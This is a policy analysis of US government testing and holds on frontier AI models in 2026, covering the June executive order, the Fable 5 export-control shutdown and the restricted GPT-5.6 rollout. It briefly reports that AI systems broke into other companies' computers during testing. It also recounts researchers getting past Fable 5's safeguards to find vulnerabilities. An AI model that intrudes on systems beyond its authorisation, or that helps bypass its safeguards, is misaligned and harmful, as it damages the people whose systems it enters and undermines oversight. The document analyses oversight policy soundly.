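The order does not define who can be a trusted partner. It gives only the purpose of early access, which is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

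### What the 30 days run up to

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first of these partners. General release comes later, and the order sets no interval between the two releases.

Many reports misstated when the access period ends. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes access as taking place 30 days before developers plan to release their models to the public, and also presents the 30-day maximum as a fixed period. Burg and Worcester (2026), in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, similarly describe a review 30 days before "a full public release". The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, gives the correct end point,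 as does IAPS.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the 30 days run up to the October release, so the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public. If the 30 days ran up to the public release instead, the government's access would begin on 2 October, a day after the banks and utilities received the model.

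The order does not cover the case where a developer launches to everyone at once, without giving trusted partners the model first. The natural reading is that the 30-day period would then end at the launch, since any trusted partners would also get the model that day.

Under the order's voluntary sequence, the US government gets access to models before other partners. This may help explain why the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished. But the order does not forbid developers to show a model to an ally at the same time.

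### A maximum with no duty to wait

The order sets a maximum access period of 30 days but no minimum. A developer that delivers its model three days before sending it to trusted partners has therefore given access "for a period of up to 30 days". The period ends on the date developers "plan" to release the model, which they can change.

A legal waiting period starts when notice is filed, so if merging companies file two weeks late, the earliest date they can close the deal is two weeks later. The period in the order is instead counted back from a release date the developer has chosen. If the developer hands over its model two weeks late, the testers lose two weeks and the release date doesn't change.

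Section 3 also does not require the developer to wait for a result. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", with no deadline. The order gives the testers no power to postpone the release, even if they are still working on the planned date or have found something alarming. The detailed framework that the agencies wrote later may include a request to wait, but a company would have to agree to it.

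The last paragraph of section 3 bars using that section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. This limit applies only to authority drawn from section 3. Section 5 preserves any power that an agency already has by law, so the government could still restrict a model under export control law, for example. The order also does not stop Congress from passing a mandatory scheme.

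Under Section 5, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer whose request for a designation goes unanswered for months cannot use the order to demand a decision. The developer can still release the model without one, but this probably serves the developer better than the public.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a similar order in May. He postponed the ceremony and signed the final version less than two weeks later (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The blog post *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026) dates the cancelled ceremony to 21 May and attributes the change to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could "harden into de facto licensing", which a later administration could exploit. Trump said he worried that the order might weaken America's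 lead over China.

The May draft of the order set a 90-day access period. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the signed order shortened it to 30 days. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

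Accounts differ on whether the draft was mandatory, but it was most likely voluntary, like the signed version, and the main change was to the number of days. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes developers as submitting models voluntarily under both versions, and EDUCAUSE writes that the draft "would have asked" them to do so. Sacks's reported warning about the review hardening into a compulsory one also makes sense only if the draft was voluntary. *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* could suggest that the draft was compulsory, because it identifies the review scheme as the part that changed most after May and describes the signed version as a "voluntary framework".

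If so, the industry's objection suggests that companies expected to feel obliged to provide most of the draft period. EDUCAUSE describes that period as "up to" 90 days, so a company that felt no such obligation could have offered a week, and the longer period would not have slowed its releases.

A 90-day government review would have been hard to fit into the release schedules of 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff first used an early version. A 30-day review could have fitted into those six weeks if the early version was good enough to test, but a 90-day review would have taken more than twice that time.

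### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finalised the tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during testing. Sam Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models, and the administration invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests on 4 August.

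*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process, and describes the framework for developers in a separate paragraph without that word. The benchmark's classification is the most obvious reason for withholding the framework, but security is a weak reason for hiding when a review starts, how long it can last or whom a developer can ask for a second opinion.

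De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent for a middle course. For decades, the government published limits on encryption key length and computer hardware performance so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, but it kept its methods of assessing the technology classified.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the framework would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would exempt open-weight models. The order contains no such exemption. The best open-weight models were less capable than the leading American ones, so few of them might have passed the threshold in August. But testing before release would matter most for any that did, because their developers could not withdraw them afterwards.

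Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules by September, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. The exemption makes this less unfair than it sounds, but it does not help small companies with closed models.

On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. The 28 organisations that signed it ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the process. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' position. The following week, Marcus's *Secret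 US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reported that the government had given the Protect Democracy Project 132 pages of records in response to its lawsuit. Marcus called the disclosure "very" partial.

Little is known about how the government has used the framework. The NSA took a key role in the testing, and one of its leaders said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies. The administration has not published which models it reviewed or how long each review took, so outsiders cannot check whether any developer provided the full 30 days of access or, if one did, whether it then waited for the findings.

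### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

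1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
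4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company acts on them.

None of these layers is a government test, and the Accord does not require a launch to wait for any of them. The first comes closest, because a company that monitors a model during training must examine it before release, but the company does this itself. The auditor assesses the controls and could complete a satisfactory audit without trying the company's next model. The auditor also reports to the board committee, whereas testers under the June order work for the government.

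The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines, five of which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

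According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal team and the auditor are meant to "monitor model safety". That is broader than checking controls and could include testing a model before launch. A company could write such testing into its auditor's contract, which would be a real improvement if the auditor had enough time and could publish its findings. But the December commitments do not require this testing. They set deadlines for building an organisation, whereas a waiting period applies to each new product.

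The Accord also covers a different group of companies from the testing agreements. Microsoft agreed to CAISI's tests in May but did not sign the Accord. Nvidia signed it without having announced a testing agreement.

### How voluntary the scheme is

Administration spokeswoman Liz Huston, quoted by IAPP, called the June order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* describes the scheme as expressly voluntary, and the order's text supports this. Developers can benefit from taking part by learning about dangers that only classified knowledge would reveal, helping to choose the trusted partners and, as De Mooy suggests, telling customers that a model has completed a government security review.

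De Mooy nevertheless believes that companies cooperated under pressure. She argues that the process ran informally from June to August, and that the developers probably calculated that "resisting costs more than complying". In those eight weeks, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, for 19 days, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. A company that saw this might hesitate to refuse a request for 30 days of access. The developers' calculation is De Mooy's inference, but the industry's earlier objection to a voluntary 90-day period is consistent with it.

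Government contracts are another possible source of pressure to take part. TechTarget doubts that the scheme will be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or are bidding to do so. The order does not make participation a condition of federal contracts, but an agency that buys AI could prefer suppliers that have taken part.

These two readings are compatible, because the order can be voluntary while a company fears what the government might do under other laws. This fear can lead a company to give testers access, and perhaps even to wait. But it works best on companies that sell to the government or need its goodwill, and it gives them no way of knowing when they have done enough. According to De Mooy, the order does not define when the period starts, the grounds for extending it or what happens when it ends. A developer under pressure could therefore face a longer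 delay than under a law with a fixed limit, and developers that feel no pressure could ignore the scheme.

### Secrecy and the NSA's double role

Other critics doubt whether the results are trustworthy. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the scheme with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can later examine. The June order instead has an intelligence agency make the main judgments internally.

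The secrecy matters even if the NSA's testers are excellent. A bank that receives a covered model cannot tell whether the government tested it for three days or 30, and Congress cannot compare the number of faults found with the number repaired. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a model fell below the threshold or its developer never asked for a designation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as having the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide whether a particular model meets it. It criticizes this arrangement because no outside experts would be there to catch mistakes. For example, if the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could avoid review unless the agency noticed its own error.

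The Federation would bring in federally funded research and development centers, which outside institutions run for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would designate qualified centers as third-party assessors. The centers already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services after an outside assessment.

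This would probably catch some technical mistakes, but the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centers. The Federation also concedes that another assessor would add time. Under the June order, a developer could refuse the extra time, and the assessor would then have to work within the same period of up to 30 days.

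Its second proposal is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. By De Mooy's count, about 100 organisations had early access by August under criteria that nobody outside the process could read. Publishing the criteria would carry little security risk, because a hospital or power company can learn how to qualify without learning how well a model can hack.

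## When the US government held models back in 2026

In June 2026, the US government kept two leading companies' newest models from most of the people who wanted to use them. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national. It also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to customers whom officials had approved. Each was a hold, meaning a government request or order that keeps a finished model from some or all users.

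### Offers, requests and orders

Under the testing agreements and the voluntary scheme in the June executive order, a company offers access but keeps control of the launch date.

Officials ask more of a company when they request a delay, because they want it to postpone a launch, withdraw a product or restrict who may use it. The company can legally refuse. It must obey a legal order or face penalties, unless it persuades the officials to withdraw the order or a court to overturn it.

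A company may treat a government request as binding if it expects an order to follow. The difference between a request and an order still matters to customers and courts. A request may be only a phone call, but an order needs a legal basis, and anyone the order harms can argue that the law does not authorize it.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity work.

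In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, although UK AISI had made progress toward one.

Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the launch. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic says the company had approval to deploy Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a similar source says only that the company told the government the date several times and the government did not object. Either way, the government could still act once the model was on sale.

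On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to help them find software vulnerabilities. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., a day after Amazon's call, users had lost access.

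Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that many customers had built the models into their own software, where a foreign employee or contractor might be using them without logging in to Anthropic's service.

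The government and Anthropic still disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A senior official told Politico that the government turned to the order only after "begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. These accounts could all be true if officials pressed the company hard but did not show it the evidence in writing.

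### The government's concern and its legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lawfare notes that the letters take effect at once, whereas the department would have to publish a proposal and invite comments before issuing an ordinary regulation.

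The letter threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties. It cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but gave no facts showing why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

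Neither fits well. Anthropic's customers send prompts over the internet and receive answers, but never the model itself. The department had treated remote access to cloud software as not being an export in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to such access. The military intelligence rule covers a list of countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national, including those from close allies.

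The department could argue that access amounts to export because a foreign developer can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the regulations exempt a program's machine-readable code from the rule on releases to foreign nationals inside the United States, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

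On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which gave a court less reason to rule on the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter before it went out. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler believed a letter imposing a licence requirement did not need their approval.

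### How serious the weakness was

Anthropic argued that the order was out of proportion. It wrote that the vulnerabilities Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5 were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. After more testing, the company reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

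Outside specialists mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. But Amazon would not discuss what it had told the government, so the public case rests heavily on Anthropic's tests and its supporters.

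The administration's better argument was about Anthropic's reaction. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access rather than dismissing it "as isolated". Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so a hole in those safeguards could in principle have exposed far more dangerous skills, and on Friday morning officials could not be sure how large the hole was. That could justify a pause of a few days for checks, but it is a weaker reason for controls that lasted 18 days.

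### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

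The government held Fable 5 back for longer than Mythos 5, although Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards. The government could name the organisations that would use Mythos 5, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5. As of 27 June, the Pentagon and the NSA had still not agreed to Fable 5's return, according to Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

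Anthropic also made three commitments, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* lists from Lutnick's letter of 30 June. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic's version is more detailed. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers "expanded early access" to the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and provide computing power for government research. It did not promise a minimum testing period or commit to waiting for the results. Anthropic had already given the government access to Fable 5 before launch, so this commitment expanded an existing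 practice.

### GPT-5.6, from request to general release

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the order against Anthropic, and officials had seen a preview of its capabilities. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, asked the company to start with a small group of partners whom the government had approved. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

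OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about the request on Wednesday 24 June. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The same day, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

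The limited launch came on Friday 26 June, hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which leaves open whether officials approved them or only received a list. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the administration had to approve the customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* puts their number at about 20, each individually approved. Both reports are consistent with what Altman told his staff.

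During the preview, CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026), 13 days after the limited launch.

OpenAI said it had agreed because a short preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It presented the arrangement as an interim one while the government worked out its announced plan to evaluate new models (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). It said it would help develop the framework and "a repeatable process" for later releases.

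It did not want this kind of government control to become the long-term default. It objected that restricted access keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer networks. The concern about defenders is the hardest to dismiss, because a hospital that is not among the 20 partners has to wait, while attackers can keep using other models. But those 20 got 13 days to find and repair flaws before GPT-5.6 was available to everyone.

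### Whether either hold was a de facto pause

Only the GPT-5.6 hold is likely to count as a de facto pause, because no law required it.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Request to withdraw, then a legal order | Request for a limited launch |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Who could use the model | No customers | About 20 approved partners |
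| Length | 18 days of controls | 13 days until general release |
| Stated concern | A way past the safeguards | Capability similar to Mythos |
| De facto pause? | No | Yes, probably |

The Fable 5 shutdown does not count as a voluntary delay before release, because the public already had the model and the government read the law as forbidding Anthropic to serve foreign users. The order did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company had no workable way to separate them from other users.

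Mythos 5 may have been subject to a short voluntary hold after Lutnick withdrew the controls. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to anyone, but it wrote the same day that it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

GPT-5.6 is a much clearer case of the government holding a model back. OpenAI was able to serve the model to customers on 26 June, but according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026), it delayed the full launch at the government's request. If OpenAI would otherwise have opened the model to everyone that day, the delay lasted 13 days.

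The true figure may be lower, because OpenAI might have started with some kind of preview anyway. In its announcement, the company also gave its own reasons for "a phased release", including that tests cannot capture every way someone might misuse a model. But Altman told employees that the arrangement was not the company's preferred long-term approach, so the request probably accounts for at least part of the delay.

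### Why OpenAI agreed

OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but by 24 June its closest rival's best models had been offline for 12 days because of an order Lutnick had signed. Lutnick was also the official Altman discussed the launch with. After the shutdown, a person familiar with the events told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk defying the White House.

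In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. OpenAI's explanation also suggests that companies were under pressure. It described a limited launch as the strongest path to a broad one, which is true only if a company expects something worse to happen when it launches broadly at once.

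The order was probably not the only reason. Before 12 June, OpenAI had no such precedent to fear, but it had already begun working with officials. It had also filed confidentially to go public, which gave it good reason to avoid a fight with the government.

On the morning of 12 June, Anthropic refused the government's request to withdraw a product that people were already using. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to put off a launch, which is a smaller sacrifice. The different responses therefore don't show that requests fail without a recent order behind them.

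### What the testing agreements contributed

The government based neither hold on a published finding from its own tests. Amazon's report triggered the action against Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed an evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that does such evaluations. But the order came within a day of Amazon's call, which left little time for a new evaluation. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on the model the government shut down and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

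CAISI had stopped publishing its reports by then, so outsiders have only the company's summary. Safeguards can also be the strongest anyone has built and still be too weak for a model with these skills, so the testers and the officials who wanted the model offline could both have been right.

Early government access mattered more with GPT-5.6. Officials knew what the model could do because OpenAI had shown it to them in advance, and they made the request because of those capabilities. Showing a model to the government early therefore also gives officials more time to ask for a delay. The request came before CAISI had finished its tests, and neither OpenAI nor the administration has publicly reported any fault that CAISI found.

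OpenAI credits the preview with improving its safeguards through work with partners and outside experts, but some of the work it described in July was done before the preview began. In its July announcement, OpenAI reported about 700,000 hours of computing on automated attacks against the safeguards, and it had already given the same figure on 26 June.

In both cases, testing was most useful for ending the hold. CAISI could check Anthropic's repairs and examine GPT-5.6 within weeks because it already had working relationships with both companies. Without a tester it trusted, the administration would have had to rely on the companies' word or keep the restrictions longer.

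### Calls for a settled process

Both companies wanted an end to case-by-case decisions. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that a law should let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At the end of June, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI instead asked for a repeatable process under the June executive order, and its announcement of 26 June did not call for legislation.

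Anthropic also wanted an agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Its draft, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could discover it

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the first score would be low because weaker models could do the same. A shared scale might have given the two sides something more definite to argue about on 12 June, though it would not have settled who decides or how fast.

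Members of Congress raised similar concerns. A letter of 18 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls, with consequences for the wider industry. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked six senior officials to explain, within 30 days, the standards for restricting a model, who decides, and how a company can present technical evidence or appeal. They argued in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that only a statute could provide a predictable process, and that customers who fear sudden shutdowns may turn to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order.

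The administration maintained that it already had a voluntary process. When news of GPT-5.6's clearance came out, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official added that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

This is correct as a description of the law on GPT-5.6, but it is hard to reconcile with what other officials said. A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). After the shutdown, an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. On 2 September, Lutnick explained in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) why he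 now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked."

Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but he told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The administration completed a framework in August that might have answered some of the senators' questions, but the framework was not public.

### After July 2026

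No similar hold on a finished model has clearly come to light since GPT-5.6's general release. The senators' August letter named only the Anthropic and OpenAI cases. OpenAI later offered GPT-6.1 Sol to paying customers, starting with Pro subscribers, and released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's release notes (2026) describe the Terra launch but mention no government limit. OpenAI says that not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra was its own choice, and Anthropic says the same of its November delays.

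The closest case is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic limited to American organisations in September, on terms similar to those on which Mythos 5 returned in June. The limit would count as a hold if officials had asked for it, but Anthropic has not said whether they did.

Another request could also have gone unnoticed. The public learned of the GPT-5.6 request because employees' accounts of Altman's memo reached reporters and OpenAI then confirmed it. Since August, the government has reviewed models under rules that only the participating companies have seen. Under those rules, a developer that waits an extra week for the testers does not have to tell anyone why.

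## What a legal objection window would add to voluntary testing

By the end of 2026, the US government could examine a new frontier model under its testing agreements or during the June executive order's access period. It had also held models back twice, once by order and once by request. None of these arrangements is an objection window, in which a company must notify a regulator and then may not deploy its model while the regulator decides whether to extend the ban. The table compares each arrangement with the eight elements of such a window.

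| Element | 2024 agreements | June 2026 order | Fable 5 order | GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | None | None | None | None |
| Trigger | A "major" new model, undefined | Classified cyber threshold | Officials' view of the security risk | Officials' view of the model's capability |
| Start of the clock | None | Up to 30 days before planned release to partners | None | None |
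| Standstill | None | None | Yes, for access by foreign nationals, with no end date | By consent |
| Power to object | Advice only | Advice only | Yes, with immediate effect | Request only |
| Default if the government is silent | Company may release | Company may release | Ban continues | Company may release, though OpenAI waited |
| Sanction | None | None | Civil and criminal penalties | None |
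| Right of review | None | None | Lawsuit; no clear route for technical evidence | None |

The entries for 2024 rely on NIST's announcement, and those for the June order rely on the order itself, because the government has not published the agreements or the detailed framework.

Developers have no duty to notify officials of a coming model, so officials learn of one only if its developer tells them. OpenAI and Anthropic told them in 2026, but a developer that said nothing would not have broken any rule. The triggers make this problem worse, because a company cannot look up a classified threshold or predict what will alarm an official.

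Under voluntary testing, delivering a model late leaves testers less time but doesn't delay the launch. If a legal objection window started on delivery, a late delivery would also delay the launch, so the company would have a reason to deliver promptly.

The government got its early look at Fable 5 through voluntary testing, and its power to stop the model came from export law. An objection window combines the two, because the same notice informs the regulator and starts a period in which it can act.

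Under the testing agreements, a slow tester could not delay a launch. But once the Commerce Department had restricted Fable 5, officials could keep the model offline by taking a long time to respond to Anthropic's repairs, because they had no deadline. FDA, by contrast, has 30 days to respond to a drug sponsor's repairs.

### The argument that voluntary testing is enough

Someone who thinks a legal window unnecessary needs four premises:

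1. Testers get enough time with each model.
2. Their tests find the dangers that matter.
3. Companies act on the findings, and delay the launch if they have to.
4. Every developer whose models could be dangerous takes part.

If all four were true, a legal window would add paperwork and some delay but would not stop any dangerous release. But they have to be true in the worst cases, because a power to object matters only when the company wants to launch and the testers have found something that should stop it.

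The evidence on time is mixed. The institutes wrote that they could have reached clearer conclusions about o1 with more time, and UK AISI had not verified GPT-5.5's final safeguards when OpenAI released the model. Defenders of voluntary access can argue that time with the finished model is the wrong measure, because UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards for months in 2025, much longer than a 30-day window would guarantee. This argument is good for safeguards, which carry over from one model to the next. It is weaker for capabilities, because a finished model may have skills that its prototype lacked. Companies could also still offer three months of access under a law that guaranteed 30 days.

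The second premise failed publicly in June 2026, when Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards despite extensive testing before launch. But a defender of voluntary testing can point out that a legal window would probably not have changed the outcome. The same people would have run the same tests, and Anthropic would have lawfully released the model after the 30 days expired.

The best objection to a window is that waiting does not make a poor test better. A law could help indirectly, for instance by starting the window only when the company has handed over a version of the model without its usual refusals. The law would also need to include a power to act after release, like the FDA's power over drug trials already running.

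A related dispute concerns whose tests the public has to rely on. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. That overlooks testing by CAISI and UK AISI. But since CAISI stopped publishing, customers usually have only the company's description of an American government test.

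Companies have a good record of fixing reported faults that are easy to fix, such as those found in ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's filters in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have also held back models for their own safety reasons, but no company has said publicly that it postponed a launch because of a fault a government institute found.

Defenders of voluntary testing can answer that no published government finding was grave enough to justify a postponement. The upgraded Sonnet had weak safeguards, for example, but so did its rivals. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the third premise is mostly untested. Officials made two expensive requests in June 2026. OpenAI agreed and Anthropic refused, which gives little reason to trust that companies will wait.

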